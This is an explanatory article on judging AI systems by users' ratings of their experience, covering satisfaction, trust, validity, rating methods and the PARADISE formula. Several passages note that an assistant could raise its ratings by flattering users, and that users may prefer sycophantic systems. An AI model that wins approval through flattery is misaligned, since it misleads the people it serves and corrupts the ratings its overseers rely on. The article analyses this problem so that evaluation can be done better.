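# Judging AI systems by how participants experienced the interaction

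## What it means to judge an AI by the participant's experience

Developers, researchers and buyers often evaluate AI systems by asking the people who used them. After a conversation, a participant might rate their satisfaction from one to five, pick the better of two assistants, or say whether the system felt like a partner. Evaluators average these answers, use the averages to compare systems, and sometimes train new systems to score higher. The practice borrows from usability research and psychological testing, where researchers have argued for decades about how useful such answers are.

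A hypothetical public library can pay for only one AI assistant to help patrons with a tax form, so it tries out two. Assistant A asks for missing receipts, questions doubtful figures and makes people go back a page. Assistant B is quick and warm, and explains each line patiently. An accountant checks the finished forms and finds fewer mistakes in those completed with A. When the library asks patrons which assistant they would like to keep, most choose B.

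The accountant's check is an outcome measure, which is a check on what an interaction achieved that does not depend on how the participant felt about it. The patrons' answers are an experience measure, which is any record of how a participant felt about or judged an interaction they took part in. Both kinds can measure the same thing, such as time saved. A patron's estimate that B saved half an hour is an experience measure, while a stopwatch reading would be an outcome measure.

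*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) sorts evaluations along three dimensions. An evaluator can look at the whole process or only the final output, take the view of the participant or a third party, and ask about quality or preference. Conventional benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) cover only one of the eight combinations, third-party judgement of output quality. Measures of experience cover the four that take the participant's view.

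### Satisfaction, enjoyment, felt collaboration, trust and preference

Evaluators often treat these five as one thing. They come apart easily in the library.

*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), the usability standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines satisfaction as the extent to which a user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using a system meet that user's needs and expectations. Satisfaction is therefore relative. If the form takes an hour, a patron who expected it to take all morning may be satisfied, but one who expected ten minutes will not be.

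Enjoyment is pleasure in the activity itself, apart from anything it produces. For example, many people are satisfied to have finished a tax form even though they didn't enjoy filling it out.

Felt collaboration is a participant's sense that the AI worked with them as a partner. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) offers two questionnaires to measure it, one on how cooperative the partner seemed and one on whether the pair felt like a team. The team questionnaire has separate parts for the team, the participant's own contribution and the partner's contribution. Its developers expected the scores to relate to trustworthiness, acceptance and usefulness, and measured each of those separately.

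Trust is an attitude about whether the system will help in future when the user is uncertain and has something at stake, so a patron might trust A with next year's form and still dread using it. Researchers do not always define trust. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for human–robot interaction, scores one trust questionnaire at only 46 percent against the catalogue's guidelines, in part because the questionnaire's developers never defined the term.

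In what follows, a preference is always a choice between two responses or two systems. A person who picks B over A has ranked them but hasn't said whether either was good. Lee and colleagues use the word more broadly, for people's attitudes in general, including enjoyment and satisfaction. That is a sensible label for one side of their grid, but it doesn't distinguish liking something from choosing it over an alternative.

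### Three claims an experience score may have to support

When someone cites a high score in favour of an AI system, they may be making any of three claims.

- **Purpose:** the experience is itself what the system is for.
- **Evidence:** the experience is a sign of something else, such as correct answers, learning or saved time.
- **Forecast:** the experience predicts what people will do, such as return or pay.

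The purpose claim fits games and companionship, and it applies in one way to every system, because people want to be treated with respect whatever else the system does. If players enjoyed a game, it did its job, and no outcome measure can overrule that. Evaluators still need to show that the score measures enjoyment and doesn't mostly reflect the wording of the question or the player's mood that day. For instance, the score should drop when designers deliberately make a game tedious, and it should agree with other measures of whether people had fun.

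Supporting the evidence claim requires measuring outcomes on the same interactions and comparing them with ratings at the right level, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose patrons rate their sessions from one to five. With assistant A, 90 percent of forms are correct; patrons with correct forms give an average rating of 4.0, and the rest give 3.0. With assistant B, 70 percent are correct, and the averages are 4.8 and 3.8. Within each assistant, correct forms go with ratings one full point higher, so the ratings seem to track correctness well. Yet the overall average is 3.9 for A and 4.5 for B. Someone who used the ratings to choose between them would pick B, which produced three times as many faulty forms. A link between satisfaction and success among one system's users does not establish that the better-liked system is more successful.

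To test the forecast claim, an evaluator has to follow people over time and see who comes back. This is in some ways the least demanding of the three claims. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, point out that an employer doesn't need to care whether a worker can manipulate blocks if the score on a block test predicts something the employer does care about. Similarly, a company can forecast renewals from satisfaction scores without a theory of satisfaction. But a successful forecast doesn't show whether returning did the customer any good.

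Participants' ratings of an interaction can be mistaken for evidence that the AI's answers were correct. In *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models*, Guo, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a questionnaire for people who have just spent up to 20 minutes on a research task with an AI model. It has nine items, each rated on a five-point scale. Some concern the exchange itself, such as how natural the model's language was, while others ask about analytical accuracy and the reliability of the information. All nine measure the participant's experience, but participants are the authority only on matters such as whether the language felt natural, not on whether the facts were right. Guo and colleagues recruited people with postgraduate training and let them choose tasks from their own fields, which should make their accuracy ratings more reliable. Those ratings are still judgements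 that nobody has checked against the facts, and an average over all nine items combines them with ratings of the exchange itself.

### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, the branch of psychology and statistics concerned with what scores mean, supplies the terms for sorting this out. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought it into computing and began with something simple, a person's height. If $h$ is the true height, then the $n$-th measurement with a ruler is

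$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n,$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is an error that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Over many measurements random errors cancel, and the average approaches $h$. Now suppose the heights come from dating profiles. Men and women both exaggerate, and men do so more often and by more. If $b$ is the average exaggeration, the average approaches $h + b$, and collecting more profiles will never remove $b$. It will only make the wrong answer look more precise.

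Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is said to measure, for a stated use. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate poor reliability with a New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though teaching rarely changes that much in a year. Differences between repeated ratings of experience are not always a sign of poor reliability, because the experience itself can change. A patron's second session with A, for example, may go better because the patron has learned the form. A rating can also be highly reliable but wrong for its purpose, as when patrons always give friendly assistants an extra half point.

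The phrase "for a stated use" is an important part of the definition of validity because people can draw several inferences from a single questionnaire, some sound and some not, and each needs its own evidence. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, extended this principle beyond tests to questionnaires, observations and ratings of every sort.

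In *Evaluating test validity*, Shepard (2016) recalls *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled in 1971 against a company that used intelligence tests to select employees for higher-level jobs. The tests disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the company had no evidence that the scores were related to performance in those jobs. The ruling did not depend on whether the tests measured intelligence.

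Some theorists prefer a narrower definition. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden hold that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By that standard the library's satisfaction ratings could be valid, since satisfied patrons do give higher marks, and whether to choose B because of them would be a separate policy question. Shepard replies that the public, the courts and officials have learned to take "valid" to mean "adequate for its purpose", and that experts cannot now quietly substitute a narrower meaning. The wider definition also suits AI ratings better, because hardly anyone doubts that ratings reflect feelings to some extent; the dispute is over how the ratings may be used.

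Messick names two ways a score can go wrong. It can be too narrow and miss important parts of what it should measure, as when a single question about "overall satisfaction" overlooks that a patron felt patronised. It can also reflect something extraneous, such as the speed of the replies. What counts as extraneous depends on the claim the score is meant to support. An assistant's courtesy belongs in a rating of whether patrons felt respected, but it biases a rating used as evidence that the forms were correct. Evaluators therefore have to settle what an experience measure is for before they can list its biases.

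None of this yields a pass mark, because validity, as Jacobs and Wallach insist, is always a matter of degree. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) treat the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social-science measurement. They add that evidence gathered in one context may not carry over to another, so evaluators have to examine validity again for each new use. For example, evidence that a satisfaction questionnaire works for airline bookings doesn't show that it works for tutoring.

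### Diagnostic or evaluation target

The same score can be used in two different ways. Suppose the library notices that satisfaction with A drops sharply among patrons who reach page four. Staff read the conversations and find a badly worded question. Here they use the score as a diagnostic, to decide where to look, and they check before acting. Even a noisy or slanted rating can be useful in this role.

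A measure becomes an evaluation target when people use it to choose, rank or train systems. If the library keeps whichever assistant scores higher without further checks, any systematic error in the scores affects the decision. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar distinction for psychological tests. They wrote that until there is evidence that a test is valid, it can at best suggest things for other evidence to confirm, and it should not decide a case.

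Ratings used as targets present a further difficulty because developers work to raise them. Cronbach and Meehl argue that a school test is valid as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching raises a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, but not if it raises only the score. An AI developer can similarly raise a rating by making the system's explanations clearer, so that patrons fill in better forms, or by having the system compliment patrons. To be a suitable target, the rating would have to respond to clearer explanations and stay mostly flat when the system adds compliments.

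How much evidence a target needs depends on the consequences of using it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each consequential claim about a system. It sets no universal threshold. The assessor weighs how severe the errors would be, who would bear them, whether anyone could reverse them and what alternatives exist. A developer could reasonably choose a greeting by user vote, but would need much more evidence to train a medical assistant on user ratings.

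### Why ask participants at all

It would be easy to conclude that the library should trust the accountant and ignore the patrons. There are good reasons not to.

Users know their own goals. ISO defines effectiveness as the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals, and in everyday use those goals are mostly specified by the user. The accountant assumes that patrons came for a correct form. Someone who wanted to understand the form, so they could fill it in alone next year, had a different goal, and B's patience may have served it better. Being independent of users' feelings doesn't make an outcome measure more objective if it checks the wrong outcome.

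Many tasks people bring to AI systems also have no answer key, such as writing a wedding toast or working out how to break bad news to a friend. Wallach and colleagues note that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally agreed labels to check a measurement against. Where an answer key does exist, it may be poor. Cronbach and Meehl warn that the criterion used to check a test is sometimes no more valid than the test itself. Their thermometer example supports human judgement as a starting point, because people first checked thermometers against their own sense of hot and cold and only later came to trust the thermometer more. Benchmarks need validating too, but according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), AI evaluators have paid limited attention to whether their instruments measure what they are supposed to.

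Participants can also judge how the system treated them, and they are the best witnesses to whether an exchange was humiliating. An assistant could produce a flawless tax form while making a patron feel stupid, and an accountant checking the form would never know. The ISO standard, confirmed in 2023, makes satisfaction a component of usability alongside effectiveness and efficiency. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of how research on AI ethics and research on AI safety relate, quotes Ibrahim and colleagues as saying that existing evaluations can measure what a model does but "cannot measure its impact on human perception and behavior".

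These arguments are strong for the purpose claim but much weaker for the evidence claim. People can know what they want without being able to tell whether they got it. The patron who needs help with a tax form is, almost by definition, poorly equipped to spot a mistake in it, and the same may be true for much of what people ask of AI. How often participants notice errors, or correctly judge how much time they saved, is an empirical question.

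If satisfaction depends on expectations, participants' ratings could fall as expectations rise, even if the system stays the same or improves. Participants may also give higher ratings to sycophantic systems, which agree with or flatter them more than the facts or their interests justify. They may differ so much in what they value that the average rating describes few of them. Even if ratings track real benefit today, they might stop doing so once developers compete on them or train systems to raise them.

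## How an experience is turned into a rating

Participants form a score for a conversation only when an evaluator asks for one. The evaluator must first decide when to ask, whether to ask for a score or a choice between two systems, and whether to ask the participant or someone who has only read the transcript. These decisions affect the answer, sometimes enough to change which system is rated higher.

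Most head-to-head comparisons of the methods date from 2019 to 2023, when chatbots often repeated themselves and lost track of the topic. Those systems' scores are out of date, but the methods probably still have the same weaknesses, since these come mostly from how people answer questions.

### Rating every turn

In a per-turn evaluation, the participant marks each reply as it arrives, and the evaluator reports the average mark or the percentage of replies that passed. The marks can show where a conversation went wrong. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) chat with four chatbots and mark every reply. Workers approved of 67 percent of the first replies from a chatbot trained only on Reddit posts, but only 46 percent of its sixth replies.

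Asking for ratings during a conversation interrupts it. Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* that repeated requests annoy users and make the exchange less fluid, so the evaluator measures a slightly worse experience than users would normally have.

A plain average also gives a greeting as much weight as the reply that answered the question. When Smith and colleagues asked workers to choose between a large model and a small one at each turn, the large model won only 26 percent of first turns on the preference question, probably because it said "Hi" less often.

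### Rating the whole conversation

The more common method is to ask each participant for a single Likert rating at the end and average the ratings. A single rating is easy to collect, doesn't interrupt the interaction, and lets participants consider faults that only appear over several turns, such as repetition.

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) compared 28 versions of a chatbot. For each version, more than 100 crowdworkers exchanged six turns with the chatbot and answered eight questions, most on a four-point scale. The team adjusted the scores statistically because some raters mark more strictly than others. Versions that repeated themselves less scored higher on every aspect of quality. The best versions came close to human scores for being engaging but not for seeming human, a difference that one question about overall quality would have hidden.

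Participants could also tolerate frequent questions. One version asked a question in 99.5 percent of its replies, but only 11.9 percent of workers said it asked too many.

An end rating lets participants decide how much each part of the conversation counts. According to the peak-end rule in psychology, people judge a past episode mainly by its most intense and final moments, and largely ignore how long it lasted. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked volunteers to hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

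Smith and colleagues found signs of something similar with chatbots. Marks for later turns tended to predict the final rating better than marks for earlier ones, which suggests that recent replies counted more. They did not test whether the best or worst moments had extra influence.

Uneven weighting can reverse a ranking. Suppose a patron of the library in the earlier example rates six turns with each assistant. Assistant A is tiresome for most of the session but finishes with a complete form. Assistant B is pleasant until the last turn, when it can't explain how to submit the form.

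| Assistant | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4.0 |

B wins on the per-turn average. Now suppose the patron's end rating $R$ mixes that average $\bar{r}$ with the last turn $r_6$, giving the last turn an extra weight $w$:

$$R = (1-w)\,\bar{r} + w\,r_6.$$

A scores $3.5 + 1.5w$ and B scores $4 - 2w$. The scores are equal when $w$ is one seventh, and A scores higher for any larger value. With $w = 0.3$, A scores 3.95 and B scores 3.4. A patron who strictly followed the peak-end rule, averaging the best moment and the last, would give A a 5 and B a 3.5.

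In Smith and colleagues' data, workers marked 39 percent of the Reddit model's replies as interesting, against 35 percent for another model, but at the end they rated the other model more interesting, by 3.76 to 3.30. With roughly 400 marks per model, the four-point gap in the per-turn figures could easily be chance, so the example illustrates a reversal but doesn't prove one.

Work on current models hints at the same divide. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), eleven people held 200 conversations with language models, compared alternative replies at every turn, and rated the model's emotional skills at the end. Eleven models then tried to predict those answers. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting the turn-by-turn choices and second worst at predicting the end ratings, while Qwen 2.5 72B was the worst at predicting the choices and the best at predicting the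 ratings. This reversal would be odd if end ratings simply added up people's preferences about individual replies. However, the two tasks also differed in format, since one involved choices and the other involved marks on a scale.

The per-turn average better measures how pleasant the session was while it lasted. The library should probably use the end rating to predict who will come back, because people in the cold-water experiment chose based on how they remembered the experience.

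### Choosing between two systems

A rater who chooses between two systems doesn't need a stable idea of what "four out of five" means. These choices give each system a win rate, the percentage of comparisons it wins, and evaluators can combine many win rates into a ranking with a statistical model such as Bradley–Terry.

Li, Weston and Roller (2019) developed ACUTE-EVAL, a widely used method for comparing whole conversations. A judge reads two conversations side by side, having taken part in neither, and answers a question about the chatbots, such as which is more interesting. On one set of chatbots, the method found statistically significant differences in eight of ten pairings, compared with six for Likert ratings. Researchers can also compare a new system with an old one by reusing the old system's transcripts instead of running it again.

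The wording of the question made much difference to how often judges agreed. When Li and colleagues asked which speaker was more boring, 69.6 percent of judges gave the most popular answer. When they asked judges to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to say which was more interesting, 86.7 percent agreed. Both figures come from about 20 judges rating a single pair of conversations, which the researchers had picked because the better one was obvious. Agreement would presumably be lower for pairs that were closer in quality. Li and colleagues also note that high agreement doesn't guarantee that judges understood the question as the researchers meant it.

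Asking people to choose between chatbots can reveal differences that don't appear in ratings. See and colleagues expected chatbots that used rarer, more specific words to seem more interesting, but participants' ratings showed no clear improvement. So they showed pairs of these conversations to other crowdworkers, who preferred the three more specific versions to the ordinary chatbot in 84, 76 and 56 percent of comparisons. See and colleagues suspect that the original participants had rated the task (getting acquainted while playing an assigned character) rather than the chatbot. They may be right, but the second group had read the conversations instead of taking part in them, so it's hard to know whether that or the switch from ratings to choices made the difference.

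Evaluators can also ask participants to choose between systems at every turn. The participant sees one reply from each system and picks the better one, which becomes part of the conversation. This catches a nonsensical reply immediately. However, the resulting conversation can mix replies from both systems, and neither system has to recover from a bad reply of its own that the participant rejected.

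In the cheapest variant, there is no participant. Two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, and judges compare the transcripts. Li and colleagues found that this produced nearly the same ranking as conversations with people, with one large exception. A model from the company Hugging Face had beaten three other chatbots when people talked to it, but it came last in this test because its conversations broke down when it talked to itself, which no user would have experienced.

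### Five methods on the same chatbots

Smith and colleagues tested which of these methods best detects a difference between systems. Workers played a character from a short description and exchanged six messages with a chatbot. The main system was BlenderBot 3B, a Facebook model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its replies had to meet a minimum length. They compared it with the same model without the minimum, a much smaller version, and the Reddit model, which was the same size as BlenderBot 3B but had no further training on dialogue.

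The table gives the percentage of comparisons that BlenderBot 3B won on the question of which system the worker would prefer. For the two methods in which workers rated one system at a time, Smith and colleagues repeatedly sampled ratings for both models and counted how often BlenderBot 3B scored higher.

| Method | Against no minimum length | Against smaller model | Against Reddit model |
|---|---|---|---|
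| Choice at every turn | 74 | 49 | 93 |
| Choice between whole conversations | 77 | 56 | 70 |
| Choice between self-chats | 82 | 55 | 66 |
| Mark for every turn | 55 | 59 | 64 |
| Rating at the end | 58 | 60 | 71 |

The samples were fairly small, averaging 231 judgements per comparison and question when participants chose at every turn, and 324 when they chose between conversations. Each model received about 411 marks for individual turns but only 68 end ratings.

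No method was best for every comparison. Side-by-side choices picked up the difference in length, presumably because two columns of text make it conspicuous. Choices at every turn were the most sensitive to missing dialogue training, since a nonsensical reply is hard to overlook mid-conversation. Asked which system sounded more human, people choosing at every turn picked BlenderBot 3B over the Reddit model in 93 percent of comparisons, while people reading finished conversations picked it in 54 percent, which is close to chance. End ratings were slightly better than the other methods at separating the large model from the small one.

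These figures measure each method's sensitivity, not its validity. Smith and colleagues assumed that BlenderBot 3B was the better system and gave a method credit for favouring it strongly. They also dropped the opening turns and counted whole conversations as wins or losses because this widened the gaps. If people like long replies, a method that draws attention to length will score well by this standard even when the extra words are padding.

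In one study, ratings of single systems depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because a different mix of workers was online. All four models had to be tested at the same time to make their scores comparable. An evaluator who compares this month's average satisfaction with last month's may therefore be comparing two different groups of raters, even if no one's expectations have changed.

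### Customers and experts in the Alexa Prize

Paid workers at least have a reason to answer carefully. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, Liang, Zou and Yu (2020) studied ratings from ordinary customers in the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams build chatbots that people talk to through Alexa. Their data were 3,608 conversations about films with Gunrock, the 2018 winner. At the end of each conversation, the customer rated from one to five how likely they were to talk to the bot again.

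Forty-four percent of users gave a five, and only 11 percent gave a one. Online reviews show the same lopsided pattern. With so many top scores, it is hard to tell a good conversation from an excellent one. Amazon's researchers had found that users who gave several conversations the same score could still say clearly which they preferred. When Liang and colleagues asked an expert to rate 50 of the conversations that had received a five, the expert gave 27 of them a four or less.

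Next, two researchers with experience of conversational systems judged 400 pairs of conversations. They had to imagine being the user and say which conversation would make them more likely to return. They agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.83. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Yet in about a third of the pairs, the conversation they preferred was not the one with the higher customer rating. The disagreement depended on how far apart the customers' ratings were:

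| Gap between the two customer ratings | Pairs in which the experts disagreed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% |
| 2 points | 38% |
| 3 points | 22% |
| 4 points | 16% |

When customers' ratings of two conversations differed by one point, the ratings predicted which conversation the experts chose little better than chance. Liang and colleagues conclude that the ratings are very noisy. They built a program that discards suspect ratings and learns from the rest, and its choices matched the experts' on 89.2 percent of new pairs.

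The results support only the narrower conclusion that single ratings from casual users are a poor way to find individual bad conversations. As Liang and colleagues accept, averages over large numbers of ratings can still show which of two systems people like better. Where customers and experts disagreed, the customers weren't necessarily wrong. The question was whether the customer wanted to come back, and the experts had to guess. Two experts with similar training can agree with each other and both be wrong about what a customer wanted. To find out who was right, the researchers would have had to check which customers returned.

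### What outsiders can judge

Outside ratings are convenient because any number of readers, or an LLM judge, can rate a transcript long after the participant has left. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) tested whether such ratings can replace those of participants. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots and rated them, and then other groups judged the same conversations from transcripts. Agreement on overall quality between the students and professional crowdworkers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which resembles kappa), was 0.23 for Likert ratings and 0.16 for choices. The groups agreed more when the researchers compared chatbots over many conversations, particularly with Likert ratings. A small group of chatbot developers saw larger differences between the systems than any other group did.

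Readers don't agree much with one another either. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, asked crowdworkers to read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and to answer 18 questions from the point of view of the person seeking advice. The reliability of a single reader was 0.30 for satisfaction, 0.15 for rapport and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging helps. If one reader has reliability $R_1$, the average of $k$ readers has

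$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}.$$

With about five readers, satisfaction ratings have a reliability of 0.69, but rapport ratings reach only 0.47. By this formula, it would take about thirteen readers to measure rapport as reliably as five measure satisfaction. Müller and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which readers' general impression influenced their answers about trust, accuracy, usefulness and much else.

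Outsiders' judgements often don't match the participant's own answers. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotion labels that people and language models gave to written posts with the writers' own labels. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 for both people and models. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 assistant replies that 90 users had rated for satisfaction during tasks such as planning a trip. Ordinary LLM judges' scores correlated with the users' own ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match. Predictions based on the user's past ratings did better. Reusing a score that the same user had given in an earlier exchange reached 0.33, and a judge with a summary of the user's past ratings reached 0.36.

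Evaluators can easily miss this problem if they check LLM judges only against other outsiders. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) asked pairs of annotators which of two systems a user would find more satisfying. The annotators agreed with each other 47.4 percent of the time (kappa 0.189) and with two LLM judges 59 percent of the time. The judges did at least as well as a second human reader, but that is a low bar, and neither figure measures agreement with the user.

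Outsiders agree more with each other when evaluators ask them what happened rather than how it felt. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, proposed ABC-Eval, a method in which trained annotators go through a transcript and answer yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it contradicts something the chatbot said earlier, ignores the user, or gets a fact wrong. The result is the percentage of replies with each behaviour. On the same 400 conversations, most of these labels produced higher agreement than Likert ratings or choices did. Agreement among annotators from the same company ranged from 0.13 to 0.41 for Likert ratings of the eight qualities they judged, and from 0.10 to 0.51 for choices.

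The counts also distinguished the chatbots well. The rate of factual errors separated all six pairs of chatbots, while end ratings of overall quality separated one pair, as did choices. Across the other qualities, Likert ratings usually detected more differences than choices did, the opposite of what Li and colleagues had reported. But collecting the counts with ABC-Eval took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 for a set of end ratings.

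But a count can be reliable and sensitive without reflecting the participant's experience. Finch and colleagues found that failures of empathy, irrelevant replies and self-contradiction predicted the quality ratings given by the students who had held the conversations. Measures of factual knowledge, including the error rate that separated every pair, were poor predictors. Either the students didn't notice the factual errors or they didn't much mind them in casual conversation.

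### Questionnaires for teamwork and intelligence

Some experiences are too complex to measure with one question. Researchers who study people working with robots use questionnaires with several items for each quality, and average the answers so that the wording of any one item matters less.

The roboticist Guy Hoffman developed scales for fluency, the sense that two partners' actions mesh smoothly. People rate how far they agree with statements such as "The human-robot team worked fluently together" and "The robot contributed to the fluency of the interaction." Other items ask about trust in the robot and its commitment to the team, so the scales come close to measuring felt collaboration. Hoffman also proposed timing measures, such as how long each partner waits for the other. These are a useful check because a person can feel that a task went smoothly despite standing idle for much of it.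 Evaluators need to be careful when applying the items to chatbots, since a person who has only exchanged text might take "fluently" to mean fast replies or good grammar.

The Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009, measures people's impressions of the robot itself, including how humanlike, lifelike, likeable, intelligent and safe it seems. People rate its perceived intelligence on five-point scales that run from incompetent to competent, ignorant to knowledgeable, irresponsible to responsible, unintelligent to intelligent, and foolish to sensible. The average is a reasonable measure of how intelligent the robot seemed, but not of how much it knew.

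Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* that even long questionnaires, such as one with 90 items, can miss whatever their designers didn't anticipate. They describe a robot that recommended wine in a supermarket. It suggested a suitable wine to a customer and showed a picture, but when the customer asked where to find the bottle, it could name only the general category, which left two shelves to search. The customer complained, ignored the recommendation and chose a different wine.

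## Predicting satisfaction from task success and effort

If people are satisfied mainly when a task succeeds with little effort, then a high satisfaction score is decent evidence of both success and low effort. Researchers have tested this idea for nearly thirty years, first on telephone systems and later on chatbots. They usually measure success and effort directly, then test how well the two together predict the satisfaction users report.

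### The PARADISE formula

In the 1990s, two experimental telephone systems gave out Italian train times. When a caller asked to leave from Torino and the system misheard the city, Agent A asked whether the caller meant Trento before continuing, while Agent B included its guess in the next question and left the caller to correct it. Agent A completed more transactions, but its conversations were about twice as long. The researchers who tested the systems could not determine whether the difference in completed transactions or in length mattered more.

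Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed to settle such questions with users' ratings. They took satisfaction as the thing to maximise and defined

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\, N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\, N(c_i).$$

Here $\kappa$ is task success. The evaluator writes a key of the information that should change hands, such as the departure city and the train time, and checks each conversation against it. If $P(A)$ is the proportion of entries that match the key and $P(E)$ is the proportion that would match by chance, then

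$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}.$$

This is the same kappa that measures agreement between raters, except that the key replaces the second rater. Correcting for chance makes easy and hard tasks more comparable, since a system that guesses between two options will be right half the time.

Each $c_i$ is a cost, meaning anything designers want less of, such as elapsed time or the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. The function $N$ turns each quantity into a z-score,

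$$N(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma_x},$$

which is its distance from the average in standard deviations, so that seconds and utterances can go into one formula. The weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ come from linear regression, which finds the values that best reproduce the users' satisfaction ratings.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data. Over 100 conversations with each agent, 79.5 percent of A's entries match the key and 59 percent of B's do. Chance agreement is 7.9 percent, so $\kappa$ is 0.777 for A and 0.555 for B. They then took a smaller set of sixteen users, eight for each agent, whose satisfaction ratings run from 1 to 6:

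| Agent | Satisfaction | κ | Utterances | Repair utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.83 | 49.5 | 27.0 |
| B | 3.5 | 0.66 | 27.8 | 10.1 |

The total number of utterances drops out of the regression, partly because it rises and falls almost exactly with repairs (a correlation of 0.91). That leaves

$$\text{Performance} = 0.40\,N(\kappa) - 0.78\,N(\text{repairs}).$$

Agent A is about 0.24 standard deviations above average on success and 0.69 above average on repairs, so its score is $0.40 \times 0.24 - 0.78 \times 0.69$, or about $-0.44$. Agent B scores higher, at $0.44$, even though it gets more wrong, but with so few users the difference is not statistically significant.

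"Performance" here means predicted satisfaction, so success counts only as far as it affects the ratings. If patrons of the library in the earlier example can't tell a correct tax form from a faulty one, correctness won't predict their ratings, and the regression will set $\alpha$ close to zero. An evaluator who ranks assistants by the formula will then give correctness almost no weight. For an evaluator who is only trying to understand the ratings, the small $\alpha$ would be a useful warning that they don't reflect correctness.

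Walker and colleagues also applied the weights to parts of a conversation. For the part in which the agent corrects the departure city, A's approach scores $-0.28$ and B's $0.45$, so a designer would choose B's. This assumes that the same things satisfy people in each part as in the whole conversation, which Walker and colleagues said researchers should test. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues (2016) gave reason to doubt this assumption when they found that satisfaction with a whole task could not be reduced to satisfaction with the separate queries. The weights also changed with the task, as completion mattered a great deal for making a phone call, while effort was the key factor in planning a night out.

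Once an evaluator has the weights, the formula can predict satisfaction without further questionnaires. A follow-up paper, Walker, Litman and colleagues' *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE* (1998), suggested using the predictions as feedback for an agent to learn from. But the 1997 paper warned against applying a formula to other systems or tasks without rechecking it. It also acknowledged that a better solution, such as an express train instead of a local one, does not raise $\kappa$.

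### How much of satisfaction it explains

The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the formula accounts for. It is 92 percent in the invented example but much lower for real users.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, tried the method on a spoken weather service. Speech recognition errors tend to outweigh every other influence on satisfaction, so they had a hidden person listen to the users in place of speech recognition software. This person also managed the conversation in the first experiment, which had 76 users, while software managed it in the second, which had 68. After they removed about a tenth of the observations as outliers, the formula explained 58 percent of the variation in satisfaction in the first experiment and 26 percent in the second. With all observations included, it explained 44 and 18 percent.

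The two formulas had no predictors in common. In the first experiment, satisfaction fell most sharply with the number of times the system said it did not have the requested information. The service drew on a very sparse source of weather data, so this was presumably often the right answer, but users still rated the system lower for it. In the second experiment, satisfaction fell when the system kept checking what users had said and when tasks took longer, and it rose slightly with $\kappa$.

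Some of this instability comes from the regression. When two measures of effort rise together, as the numbers of utterances and repairs do, we can't tell from the data which of them annoyed people, and a small change in the sample can shift the weight from one to the other. Hajdinjak and Mihelič therefore recommend dropping one predictor from any pair that correlates above 0.7. They also point out that satisfaction ratings need converting to z-scores too, which earlier papers hadn't mentioned, and that predictions are usually more accurate after conversion back to the original scale.

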